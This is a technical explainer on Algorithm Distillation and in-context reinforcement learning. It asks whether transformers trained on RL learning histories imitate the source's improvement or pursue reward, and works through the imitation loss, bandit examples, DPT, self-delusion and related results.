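# Do transformers trained on learning histories imitate improvement or pursue reward?

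## How a transformer is trained on the history of a learner

Algorithm Distillation (AD) is a method of training a neural network to predict the actions that a reinforcement-learning algorithm takes while learning a task, from its first attempts to competence. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), of DeepMind, introduced it in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. Their network was a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, which takes in a sequence and outputs probabilities for what comes next. After training, they froze the network's weights and ran it on new tasks, where its scores still rose with practice.

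Researchers disagree about what explains this improvement. The model may be reproducing the way its source got better, choosing actions for the reward they bring, or following some rule too narrow to count as either. The disagreement matters in AI safety because some arguments there depend on whether a network trained for one objective can end up pursuing another.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

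Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At each time step, an agent receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a reward, a number that the environment computes and that may be zero at nearly every step. Most tasks are divided into episodes, which are attempts of limited length, and the environment resets after each one. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Textbooks often write it as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

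A policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into a probability for each possible action. Learning here means changing the policy so that the return goes up. An agent that has never received a reward has no rewarded actions to repeat, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. When a reward arrives, the agent has to work out which of its earlier actions caused it, a problem called credit assignment.

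An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm stores what it learns in the weights of a network and adjusts them after each batch of experience, often over thousands of episodes. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for agents that solve new tasks without updating their weights, by conditioning on extra input, called the context, such as a record of their own observations and actions. Because the weights are fixed, any improvement during a run has to come from what the context contains and how the weights respond to it.

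### Algorithm Distillation step by step

Laskin and colleagues start from an observation about learners in general. Whatever goes on inside a learning agent, its next action is some function of its past experience. Write that experience as a history,

$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \dots, o_t, a_t, r_t),$$

with $o$ for observations, $a$ for actions and $r$ for rewards. They then define an algorithm as a policy conditioned on a history long enough to span the learner's updates. On this definition one can copy an algorithm in the way one copies a policy, by training a network to predict its actions.

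To collect training data, the experimenters draw a task at random from a family of similar tasks, such as finding a goal hidden at a particular place in a room. They train a reinforcement-learning algorithm, called the source algorithm, on that task from scratch until it converges on an optimal policy. They save every observation, action and reward, and this record is one learning history. They then repeat the process with a new task and a fresh learner. A learning history contains no weights or gradients, so the transformer has access only to the behaviour that the source algorithm's updates produced, not to its update rule.

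The choice of histories affects what the model learns. In the original navigation experiments, each history came from a single task whose goal stayed the same in every episode. According to the survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a model trained on such stationary histories may learn to keep relying on older behaviour that once earned a high return, whereas histories in which the task or reward changes may teach it to adapt.

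Next comes the training of the transformer. It is a causal one, meaning that each prediction can draw only on earlier parts of the sequence. The cost of running a transformer grows with the square of the sequence length, and full learning histories are very long, so the experimenters train it on excerpts that start at random points and run across several episodes. At every step in the excerpt the model outputs a probability for each action, and training minimises the imitation loss:

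$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\!\left(A = a_t^{(n)} \,\middle|\, h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the transformer's weights, $n$ runs over the $N$ learning histories, and $t$ runs over the steps in each. The quantity inside the logarithm is the probability that the model gives to the action the source took, given the history so far and the current observation. A step where this probability is 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, compared with about 1.6 when the model guesses uniformly among five actions and gives each a probability of 0.2.

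Reward appears in this formula only inside $h$, as part of the input. No term depends on the return, and nothing in training pushes the model towards actions that score well. If the source walked away from the goal early in its learning, the model lowers its loss by predicting those steps. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), who later applied the method to simulated robots in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, contrast it with other methods of learning to learn, which usually maximise expected return. The model might still learn to improve, because the source improves as its history goes on. Laskin and colleagues argued that to predict the source's actions accurately, a model must infer from the context both the source's current policy and the somewhat better policy that comes next.

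The last step is to freeze the weights and test the model on a new task, starting with an empty context. The model receives an observation and outputs action probabilities. The experimenters sample an action from these and carry it out, then add the observation, action and reward to the context and repeat the cycle. Once the context reaches its fixed length, each new transition pushes out the oldest. The model gets no demonstration, task label or target score. Its context now holds the results of its own behaviour rather than the source's, as it did in training.

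### The test environments

A task can show in-context learning only if the model cannot solve it on sight. Laskin and colleagues therefore looked for environments with many possible tasks, observations that do not reveal the task, and episodes short enough for several to fit in a small transformer's context.

In Dark Room, the simplest environment, the agent moves about a 9 × 9 grid to find a goal it cannot see. It observes only its own coordinates. At each step it can go up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and it receives a reward of 1 whenever it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 20 steps and always begins at the centre of the grid. The goal can be in any of the 81 cells, which gives 81 tasks. No cell is more than eight moves from the centre, so 20 steps are plenty for an agent that knows where the goal is. But even an agent that never retraced its path would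 visit at most 21 cells in an episode, so blind search will often take several episodes. A harder version enlarges the grid to 17 × 17 and gives the reward only once per episode.

In Dark Key-to-Door, the agent must first find an invisible key and then an invisible door, earning a reward of 1 for each. The key and the door can each be in any of 81 cells, so there are 81² = 6,561 tasks. Episodes last 50 steps, and the agent starts each one in a random place.

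Watermaze is a three-dimensional environment modelled on a classic animal-learning experiment in which the subject has to find a hidden platform in a pool. The agent receives first-person colour images of 72 × 96 pixels and has eight actions for moving and turning. Patterns on the walls can serve as landmarks. Episodes again last 50 steps and begin at the centre. The platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so the number of tasks is unlimited.

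In all of these task families, the rules and the layout stay the same and only a location varies. A "new task" in Dark Room is a new pair of coordinates. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) reran Dark Room for *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* and split the 81 goals nine to one between training and testing, which leaves about eight goals for the test.

### The founding results

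Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for the Dark environments from A3C, an algorithm that raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. They collected 4,000 for Watermaze from a version of DQN, which estimates the future return of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The transformer was tiny compared with language models, with four layers and 64-dimensional embeddings. They trained five copies from different random seeds and evaluated each on 20 further seeds, with one test task per seed, for 100 runs in all. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes in the Dark environments and 160 in Watermaze.

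AD's return rose over the run in every environment, while a control model trained only on expert behaviour failed to learn in most of them. The benchmark was RL², an earlier agent that learns to adapt across episodes by maximising reward directly, trained for a billion steps. AD matched RL²'s final performance on the Dark tasks and came within 13% of it on Watermaze. This is striking because AD never interacted with an environment during training and its loss did not depend on the return. In Dark Key-to-Door, AD came close to optimal play even though most of the test tasks used combinations of key and door that were absent from the training data.

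The training histories had to cover many tasks. When trained on histories from 1, 9 or 18 Key-to-Door tasks, the model showed no learning on test tasks. With 37 to 151 tasks, it learned a little. The best models were trained on histories from 1,212 or 2,424 tasks, roughly 18% and 37% of all possible tasks.

AD also needed far fewer steps than its source to reach a good policy, though the source's final performance was slightly better. Laskin and colleagues attribute the faster learning to the form of the data. Their A3C source ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel and pooled what they learned, so each copy improved faster than it could have from its own experience alone. The transformer learns to predict the histories of these individual copies. They got a similar gain from a source with only one copy by running A3C for 2,000 episodes on each of 2,048 Key-to-Door tasks and keeping every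 tenth episode. The model trained on these 200-episode histories learned much faster than A3C had.

Researchers have since applied the method to larger models and to robots. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model on 87 control tasks from four domains. It came close to expert level on those tasks but could not yet handle substantially new ones. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) added AD-style training to robot models that act on camera images and instructions in ordinary language. Average success on six simulated tasks outside the training set rose from 53.3% to 60.6%.

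### How much context the learning needs

If the context covers only part of one episode, it contains no improvement for the model to extrapolate. Laskin and colleagues tested this by training models with different context lengths. The first signs of learning appeared when the context was about as long as an episode, so most of the previous episode was still in context when a new one began. Near-optimal learning required two to four episodes of context.

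The test environment is given as Dark Room in the main text but as Dark Key-to-Door in the figure caption. The two have episodes of different lengths, so "two to four episodes" could mean 40 to 80 steps in Dark Room or 100 to 200 in Dark Key-to-Door. The caption is probably right. Elsewhere, the paper shows attention maps (pictures of which earlier inputs the model draws on) for a model on 50-step episodes whose context first fills up after 200 steps, which is four episodes of Key-to-Door. Beaussant and Mounsif also give the requirement as 200 steps.

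The amount of context needed depends on the task. Beaussant and Mounsif trained AD on four simulated robots using Mamba, a recurrent network that handles long sequences with less computation than a transformer. A two-jointed arm that had to find an unknown target learned more efficiently with a short context. A running robot that had to match an unknown speed learned properly only when the context spanned its entire history, sampled at every eighth episode.

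Ma and colleagues tested the effect of context length with a row of slot machines whose payouts were unknown. The agent got 50 pulls, then a stretch of meaningless steps without reward, then 50 more pulls on the same machines. A model with a short context lost its record of the first 50 pulls during the interruption and had to explore again. When the interruption lasted 50 steps, a model whose context covered the whole sequence kept using what it had learned.

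### Three explanations of a rising curve

On the imitation view, the model reproduces the way the source improved, and uses reward only as evidence about what the source would do next. On the reward view, the model selects actions because its context indicates that they lead to reward. On the narrow-rule view, which the LessWrong post *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* puts forward, the model has learned a shortcut fitted to the training tasks rather than a general learning algorithm.

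Suppose the goal in a Dark Room run is in a position new to the model, three cells up and two to the right of the centre. For the first few episodes, every reward in the context is zero. A model that imitates the source will wander, because the source also wandered early in its training, when its record looked like this. A model that pursues reward will also move around, searching for the goal. A model using the shortcut described in the LessWrong post will wander too, because it heads for wherever an earlier episode ended in reward and otherwise moves more or less at random.

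Once the agent reaches the goal by chance, the imitator's context looks like that of a source that has begun to succeed, and such a source would return to that cell more often. As the imitator does the same, its context comes to resemble a later stage of learning, and its next actions improve again. Son, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning*, report that models of this type inherit suboptimal behaviour from their sources, and attribute this mainly to the sources' gradual updates. The reward-seeker returns to the goal because it was rewarded there, while the model with the shortcut is following a rule that leads it there.

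In all three cases the return starts low, climbs, and levels off near the maximum. The slope of the published curves can't distinguish an imitator from the shortcut, because the curves are averages over 100 runs. An imitator should improve gradually, while the shortcut should take effect as soon as there is one success to copy, but runs that jump from failure to success at different episodes also average out to a smooth slope.

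## What the training loss asks the model to do

The learning curves fit all three views, so it helps to look at the imitation loss. A short calculation gives the action probabilities that minimize it. One can then compare these probabilities with the choices of an agent that wanted only reward.

### The best possible predictor

Take a single context $c$, including the current observation. The source may act differently on different occasions that look like $c$, so let $P(a \mid c)$ be the probability that it takes action $a$, and let $P_\theta(a \mid c)$ be the probability that the model gives to that action. The expected loss at this step splits into two parts:

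$$-\sum_a P(a \mid c)\log P_\theta(a \mid c) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_a P(a \mid c)\log P(a \mid c)}_{\text{entropy of the source}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_a P(a \mid c)\log \frac{P(a \mid c)}{P_\theta(a \mid c)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the source is. It does not depend on the model's weights, so training cannot reduce it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the source's. It is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when $P_\theta(a \mid c) = P(a \mid c)$ for every action. A perfect predictor therefore makes the source's mistakes as often as the source did.

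This argument holds regardless of how good the source was. If the source had been built to seek low reward, the same derivation would give a model that does worse with practice. The argument also holds when the histories involve no learning, such as those made by adding decreasing noise to a finished policy. It fails for methods that add a reward-maximising term to the loss, because the model then minimises a different loss.

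### What the source had and the model lacks

The source's behaviour depends on things that the context does not contain. Its network started from random weights, which all of its later experience then changed. It had reached some stage of learning, and it was playing some particular task. Write $z$ for whatever is hidden. Then

$$P(a \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(a \mid c, z)$$

so the best predictor averages over the possible sources, giving more weight to those that the context makes more probable. A network can produce the right average without computing this sum explicitly.

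Ma and colleagues derive the same formula with the task in the place of $z$, and conclude that AD learns to infer the task and then act as the source would on it. This conclusion needs qualifying because they define the source as a rule that turns the history so far into action probabilities. Given the complete history, such a rule produces the same probabilities whatever the task is, since the source's only information about the task is that history. Every term $P(a \mid c, z)$ is then equal, and the inference about the task drops out of the formula.

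The inference matters when the model has less information than the source had, as is usually the case in practice. The A3C source learned from the pooled experience of multiple copies, but each history recorded only one copy's experience. The training excerpts could also begin long after the source had started to learn.

With a short window, the model has to infer how far the source had progressed in training, a task called stage inference. Suppose a source succeeds in 10% of episodes early in training, 50% midway and 90% late, and an excerpt is equally likely to come from any of these stages. If the context shows three successes in a row, the probability is about 85% for the late stage, 15% for the middle stage and 0.1% for the early stage. Weighting each stage's success rate by these probabilities gives the best prediction, an 84% chance of success in the next episode. After three failures,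 the same calculation gives 16%.

An experiment by Laskin and colleagues fits this account. They filled the context with data from different points in a source's training, from nearly random to nearly expert play, and then let the model act. It improved on every starting policy until it was close to optimal, and did so faster when the starting policy was better. But a reward-seeking model might do the same, since a better policy also leaves more rewarded actions in the context to learn from.

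Task inference works in a similar way. In Dark Room, a reward at some cell reveals where the goal is. Movement can also be informative when the window contains no reward. If the source walks straight towards one corner, it may have found the goal there before the window began.

### Reward as evidence

Bayes' rule shows where reward enters. For a context made up of past steps $i$, with $c_i$ for what was visible at step $i$,

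$$P(z \mid c) \;\propto\; P(z)\prod_i P(a_i \mid c_i, z)\; P(r_i, o_{i+1} \mid c_i, a_i, z)$$

A reward of 1 raises the probability of the tasks and stages in which such a reward was likely. Rewards in the context can also affect $P(a \mid c, z)$ directly, because the source used them to update its policy. In both cases, rewards matter only as evidence about the source's next action. An action's expected payoff does not itself make the action more probable under the formula. If the source had always moved at random, the best predictor would ignore rewards.

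A real source learns from its rewards, so predicting its next action usually selects the same action as looking for the one that earns reward. A test can distinguish the two only if the source takes an action that it has already learned does not earn reward.

### A two-armed example

A bandit is a task in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms and sees whether it pays. A source that follows the ε-greedy rule picks an arm at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the best record. If there are two arms, ε is 0.2, and arm A has paid 4 times in 5 pulls and arm B once in 5, the source picks A with probability 0.9. Of this, 0.8 comes from following the record and 0.1 from random picks that land on A.

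Each payout is worth 1. If every payout rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start, A now pays with probability (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7, and B with probability 2/7. The table gives the expected payoff and imitation loss for models that choose A with different probabilities. The loss is in nats (units based on natural logarithms).

| Probability of choosing A | Expected payoff per pull | Expected imitation loss |
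|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.629 | 0.362 |
| 0.9 (exact imitator) | 0.671 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.710 | 0.470 |
| 1 | 0.714 | infinite |

As the model's probability of choosing A rises to 0.9, its payoff rises and its loss falls, but above 0.9 both rise. The model at 0.99 earns almost 6% more per pull than the exact imitator, but its loss is about 44% higher. Nearly all of that loss comes from the one pull in ten on which the source takes B, to which this model gives a probability of only 0.01. Further training would move the model back towards 0.9. An agent that always chose A would have an infinite loss, because it would give zero probability to B, which the source sometimes takes.

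Occasional pulls of B don't by themselves show imitation, because an agent pursuing reward with many pulls left might also try B to check whether B's poor record was bad luck. This reason weakens as evidence builds up, but an ε-greedy source with a fixed ε, and its exact imitator, would still pull B one time in ten after thousands of pulls.

### How decoding can look like a motive

These payoffs apply when the experimenter samples each action from the model's probabilities. A different decoding rule, or method of turning probabilities into actions, gives different behaviour from the same weights. If the experimenter always takes the most likely action, the exact imitator picks A every time and earns 5/7 per pull. An agent that calculated both expected payoffs and chose the larger would do the same, so someone who saw only the pulls could not tell the two apart.

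Milder changes have a similar effect. Many systems have a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 0.5, the system squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The imitator's 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, almost the same probabilities as those of the model in the table with lower accuracy but a higher payoff.

Always taking the most likely action can also hurt performance. Before any arm has given a reward, the source chooses almost uniformly, so tiny errors in the model's probabilities determine which action is most likely. In Dark Room, an agent decoded this way could repeat the same unrewarded path episode after episode, whereas sampling would have taken it somewhere new. To understand what a model is doing, an experimenter should therefore look at its probabilities as well as its actions.

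### A theorem for finite data

The derivation so far assumes unlimited data and a model that can match the source exactly. Lin, Bai and Mei relax both assumptions in *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2024). In their setting, a context algorithm generates the histories by playing the tasks, and an expert algorithm labels each step with an action for the model to predict. The expert may know things the model doesn't, such as which task is being played or how the rest of the history turns out.

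They prove that training leads the model to imitate the expert's average behaviour given what the model can see. If $\pi_E$ is the expert, $h_T$ the full history and $M$ the task, the target is

$$\bar\pi_E(a \mid h_{t-1}, o_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(a \mid h_T, M)\,\big|\, h_{t-1}, o_t\big]$$

The theorem then bounds the difference in expected total reward between the trained model and this target. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

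$$\big|R_{\text{model}} - R_{\bar\pi_E}\big| \;\le\; c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of histories, $T$ is their length and $c$ is a constant. $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many distinguishable algorithms the network could represent. $\mathcal{R}$ is 1 when the target behaves like the algorithm that collected the data, and grows as the two diverge. The last term, $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, is the error that remains even with the best available weights.

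The theorem assumes that the histories are independent draws from one distribution of tasks, that training finds the weights with the highest likelihood, and that rewards lie between −1 and 1. It also assumes that some setting of the weights comes close to the target. A context window shorter than the history can violate this last assumption, because neither different weights nor more training data can recover information that is no longer in the input.

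In AD, the source plays both roles, so the target is the source itself and $\mathcal{R}$ equals 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that a poor source gives a poor learner, however many histories there are. Because the bound limits the absolute difference in reward, a model that earned much more than its source would be failing to imitate it, as would one that earned much less.

The theorem gives only a weak guarantee for real experiments. Its bound contains the factor $T^2$, so it is informative only when the number of histories is larger than roughly the square of their length. A Dark Room run of 1,000 episodes has 20,000 steps, which would require at least 400 million histories if the constant is about 1, whereas Laskin and colleagues used 2,000. The theorem establishes the target of training, but experiments are needed to find out how close a model gets to it.

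### Predicting the best action instead

The labels determine what the loss trains the model to predict. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which predicts optimal actions. Each training example consists of a set of recorded interactions with one task, a state in that task, and the best action in that state. The experimenters can supply the best action because they know the task, but the model receives only the interactions and the state as input.

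The loss has the same form as in AD, so the same derivation applies. The best predictor gives each action the probability that it is optimal, given the recorded interactions. Sampling from these probabilities amounts to posterior sampling, which bandit researchers call Thompson sampling. This method draws one task in proportion to its probability given the interactions, then acts as if that task were the true one.

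After the ten pulls in the two-armed example, the probability that A is the better arm is 0.96. An ideal DPT would therefore pick A with probability 0.96 and earn about 0.697 per pull. The ideal AD model would pick A with probability 0.9, and an agent maximizing only its next expected payout would always pick A.

Lee and colleagues prove that a DPT model follows the same distribution of trajectories as posterior sampling if the model fits its training distribution exactly, the training data covers the relevant contexts, and the recorded actions are "compliant". Compliant actions are those chosen without any information about the task beyond what the record shows. When compliance holds, it makes no difference which algorithm collected the interactions, as long as each could have produced the same range of records. In AD, by contrast, the model learns to copy the collecting algorithm.

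In a 10 × 10 Dark Room, Lee and colleagues gave DPT interactions from random play, which had earned an average return of 1.1. On goals held out from training, DPT then averaged 61.5. AD did worse with this kind of data. They attribute this to AD's training, which teaches it to produce a better policy than the one in its context, but not necessarily the best one.

"Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning" also compares AD and DPT on the same learning histories, which came from training PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on 80 Dark Room tasks for 1,000 episodes each. The AD model learned to predict the actions in these histories. The DPT model received interactions from the same histories but learned to predict the actions of the final PPO policies, and it outperformed AD. Since both models learned from the same experience, the difference came from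 what they had to predict.

Lee and colleagues also used the same DPT weights with two decoding rules. When the set of interactions was fixed, they took the model's most likely action, which suits an agent that cannot gather more information. When the model had to collect its own data on five-armed bandits, they sampled from its predictions, and it matched hand-designed exploration algorithms. DPT was not trained to explore. It tries different arms because its prediction of which one an informed expert would choose is still uncertain.

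### When the teacher knows the task

Training a model on an expert's own trajectories creates a problem if the expert knows the task. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the expert chooses each box half the time, and that the chosen box always holds the prize.

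Now the model has to choose with no information about where the prize is, and it picks box 1 at random. In every recording where the expert opened box 1, the prize was inside, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is still one half, because opening box 1 was evidence of a prize only when the expert, who knew where the prize was, chose it. Ortega and colleagues call the error of treating the model's own choice as such evidence self-delusion.

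The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which reveal nothing about the causes that normally lie behind such actions. With $z$ for the hidden task, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what follows (including any reward), the two ways of updating are

$$P(z \mid a, o) \propto P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(o \mid z, a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(z \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(z)\,P(o \mid z, a)$$

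The version on the right, marked "do", leaves out the factor $P(a \mid z)$, so the model can learn from an action's results but not from having chosen the action.

A bandit with five arms shows how much this factor can matter. The best arm pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose all the arms start out equally likely to be the best, and the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If the model treats that pull as an expert's choice, arm 3 becomes six times as likely as any other arm to be the best. The loss cuts that ratio from six to two, which still leaves arm 3 with a higher probability of being the best than it had before the pull.

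Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of twenty pulls under each rule. When the model treated its actions as evidence, it chose a bad arm on 19 of the 20 pulls in one run, although that arm gave a reward only about a quarter of the time. In another run it kept returning to a different bad arm, and it settled on the best arm in only one. When the model treated its actions as interventions, it explored more widely in all three runs and was mostly choosing the best arm by the end.

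More recordings do not solve the problem. To learn the right update, the model must act for itself and be trained to predict what the expert would have done in the resulting situation. A fixed recording can't supply the expert's action once the model's action differs from the recorded one, because the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a different task.

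AD avoids the main form of the problem because its source had no prior information about the task, so the source's actions reflect nothing that is missing from the full history. A weaker form can return when the context window is too short to hold that history. In training, a direct walk towards a corner may show that the source had found the goal there before the excerpt began. If the model heads for a corner by chance, its own walk can wrongly count as the same kind of evidence. In Dark Room, the lack of reward in the corner should soon correct this error. Ortega and colleagues likewise expect self-delusion to have little effect where observations reveal enough about the hidden task. The error could last longer in tasks with rare or noisy rewards.

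It is sometimes useful for a model to treat its own actions as evidence about the task. Posterior sampling requires an agent to pick one possible task and act on it for a whole episode. For the proof about DPT, Lee and colleagues therefore also give the model the actions it has already taken in the current episode, and train it as if an expert had chosen them. If the model has started to walk left, it assigns more probability to goals on the left, so it keeps going left. Without those past actions as input, it could switch goals at every step.

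### Learning to search from a teacher that never searches

Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026) introduce a training method called ASTEROID in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*. In each round, the current model (the student) plays several episodes of a task without being told the hidden goal. An expert that is given the goal then completes an episode of the same task. The student trains to predict the expert's actions from the student's own earlier episodes and the expert's progress so far. The next round uses the improved student and longer contexts.

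Suppose a reward lies behind one of three doors, and the expert always opens the right one. The first student has no earlier attempts to learn from, so it picks a door at random and succeeds a third of the time. Its failures then become training contexts. After a failure at door A, the expert opens B in half of the tasks and C in the other half, so the next student learns to choose between B and C and succeeds half the time. A later student learns to open C after failing at both A and B, so the students have learned to search by imitating an expert that never does.

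The experts' trajectories must be complete. If the expert instead corrects the student at every step, the same sequence of student moves gets labels that point to different goals in different tasks. The student then learns the average of these labels and picks a new direction at each step.

Poddar and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for using the student's own attempts. If the student's average prediction error is $\varepsilon$, its shortfall from posterior sampling over $K$ episodes grows in proportion to $\varepsilon K$. A model trained on a fixed set of contexts can have a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon K^2$, because its mistakes lead it into contexts unlike those it trained on. The result depends on compliance, training that covers the histories the student produces, and a limit on how much one episode can add to the shortfall.

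They tested the method in 11 environments, including mazes and simulated robots. Under a fixed exploration budget, it achieved roughly twice the return of the methods they compared it with. On the robot tasks, it needed about a hundredth as much training interaction as reinforcement-learning methods. That advantage depends on the difficulty of the task. In a small 5 × 5 Dark Room, the reinforcement-learning methods also learned to search well. A physical robot trained with the method found and picked up a cube without cameras more often than one trained by plain imitation, though this test had only ten trials.

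These results weaken one argument for the reward view, which is that a model appears to pursue reward when it searches systematically, avoids places where it has failed and returns to places where it has succeeded. ASTEROID produces this behaviour with a loss that measures only prediction accuracy. Reward still influences the outcome indirectly, because the expert pursues it and the experimenters keep only the expert's successful episodes.

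The student also cannot learn to gather information in ways the expert never does. Suppose a sign in a side room shows which door is correct. An expert who already knows the door never visits the sign, so the student has no example of anyone reading it. An agent that planned for reward would visit the sign if the detour was short enough. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that posterior sampling is not the most efficient way to explore.

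### What the derivation leaves open

The derivation covers only contexts that the source could have produced while learning the training tasks. Ma and colleagues state this condition, and their slot-machine experiment shows why it matters. Their long-context model handled a 50-step interruption after training on interruptions of exactly that length. Its performance dropped substantially when the interruption grew to 100 or 200 steps, although a version with a compressed memory continued to match the source algorithm. The long-context model had learned to copy the source under the training conditions, but its behavior still depended on the length of the delay, unlike the source's.

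Performance can also decline gradually. In one navigation task, Poddar and colleagues trained their student only on goals 0.7 units from the starting point. It achieved 99% of the best possible return at that distance, 98% at 0.75 units, and 41% at 1.0 unit, even though the rules of movement had not changed.

The loss also doesn't determine how a network arrives at its probabilities. Lin and colleagues prove that transformers can closely approximate several well-known reinforcement-learning algorithms by constructing weights that do so. One construction uses a form of gradient descent inside the network's layers to estimate how much reward each action yields. The proof shows that a transformer could contain such an algorithm, but it doesn't establish that training would produce one.

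In the two-armed example, a network could count each arm's wins and apply the ε-greedy rule. Another could estimate the payoffs and favour the higher one, but leave 10% on the other arm because training had penalised greater certainty. A third could have memorised the right response to each common record. All three put 0.9 on arm A and have a loss of 0.325 nats, so the training loss does not distinguish between them. They could behave very differently in a context that training never covered, such as one where the arm that the source would favour no longer has the higher payoff.

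## The view that the model copies the shape of improvement

On the imitation view, the network computes roughly what the imitation loss trained it to compute. It has learned what sources at each skill level tend to do next, and it improves by applying this to its own record. The view is attractive because it needs no further assumption. A good predictor of learning histories should get better with practice when it acts on its own predictions.

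### How prediction becomes progress

The model infers the task and the stage of learning from its context, then acts as the source would slightly later. It was trained to predict the action that comes after the context, and by then the source has usually improved a little.

Suppose a source's success rate is 40% at some point and rises by two percentage points with each further episode. A context of four episodes then has success rates of 40, 42, 44 and 46%, which average 43%, and the next episode's rate is 48%. After training on many such histories, the model follows a context averaging 43% with play at 48%. At test time it does the same with its own episodes. When the new episode replaces the oldest one in the context, the average rises to 45% and the model plays at 50%. It improves by two points per episode, just as the source did. Laskin and colleagues call what the model has learned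 a policy improvement operator.

Four wins and losses are too few to distinguish a 43% win rate from a 48% win rate, but the context also contains every step the agent took. A learner that walks straight to the goal is probably further along than one that reaches it after wandering.

If the training histories showed no improvement, this loop would not improve the model's play. Laskin and colleagues' control model, which learned only from expert play, had the same architecture and multi-episode context as AD. When they filled its context with the play of a half-trained source, it improved slightly and then leveled off, while AD reached near-optimal play. This fits the imitation view but supports it only weakly, because the control's training data contained no poor play, so the loss did not determine how the model should respond to such play.

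### Predictions about pace, plateau and poor play

The view predicts that a model will improve about as fast as the source algorithm that produced its training histories. In Dark Room, a single reward reveals the goal, so an efficient reward-seeker could walk straight there in the next episode, however slowly the source had learned. A model that imitates a slow source should keep missing the goal for a while. Son, Lee and Kim report that such models inherit the effects of their sources' gradual updates, which fits this prediction.

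The prediction is strict only when the context covers the whole learning history. With a shorter context, the model must infer the stage of learning from the part it sees, so a run of good play can move it to a later stage than the source algorithm had reached by that point.

The student should also level off where the source did. Once the source's curve is flat, the next episode is no better than the ones in the context, so imitating it brings no further improvement. Beaussant and Mounsif plotted the source's final return as a ceiling for their simulated robots. AD came close to it with the two-jointed arm and fell short on the other three tasks. Both an imperfect imitator and a reward-seeker of limited skill would produce this pattern.

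By the same reasoning, a student might copy its source's setbacks. Beaussant and Mounsif considered this when choosing their source algorithms. Two of the candidates, SAC and DroQ, needed little experience but sometimes had sudden drops in performance, while PPO was slower and steadier. They warned that AD could reproduce the drops, but did not measure whether it did.

The imitation and reward views differ most when the context contains poor play but also shows where the reward is. Consider a Dark Room source that picks one of the five actions at random with probability ε and otherwise steps towards the goal, with ε falling from 1 to 0 over its history. If one step is best in each position, the source takes it with probability $1 - 0.8\varepsilon$ and takes each of the others with probability $0.2\varepsilon$. Now suppose that the last 80 steps touched the goal once, and that only 16 of them,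 the share expected by chance, were the best step. If every value of ε was equally likely beforehand,

$$P(\varepsilon \mid c) \;\propto\; (1-0.8\varepsilon)^{16}\,(0.2\varepsilon)^{64}$$

which puts ε at about 0.95 on average. The best predictor therefore gives the right step a probability of about 0.24, and each wrong step about 0.19. The context has revealed the goal, yet an imitator that samples its actions would still move almost at random, because a source with such a record would do so too. A reward-seeker would head for the goal.

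If the experimenter always takes the most likely action instead, the imitator also heads for the goal, because the action toward the goal has a probability of 0.24, compared with 0.19 for the alternatives. After a few episodes, its context is full of play that looks expert, and its probabilities become much more concentrated. The decoding rule can change how fast an imitator improves as well as its score.

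### Steeper histories and faster students

An experiment by Laskin and colleagues is relevant to the prediction about pace. They trained a transformer on only every tenth episode of the 2,000 that A3C played on each Key-to-Door task, and it learned much faster than A3C had.

A steeper learning curve in the training data gives the model a steeper curve of its own. Suppose that A3C's return climbs evenly from 0 to 2 over its 2,000 episodes, a gain of 0.001 per episode. In the thinned record, the gain is 0.01 per episode. The midpoint of a four-episode context lies 2.5 episodes before the next episode, so complete histories would train the model to score 0.0025 above the average return in its context, and thinned histories would train it to score 0.025 above. When the model acts on its own record, its return would therefore climb ten times as fast if it was trained on thinned histories.

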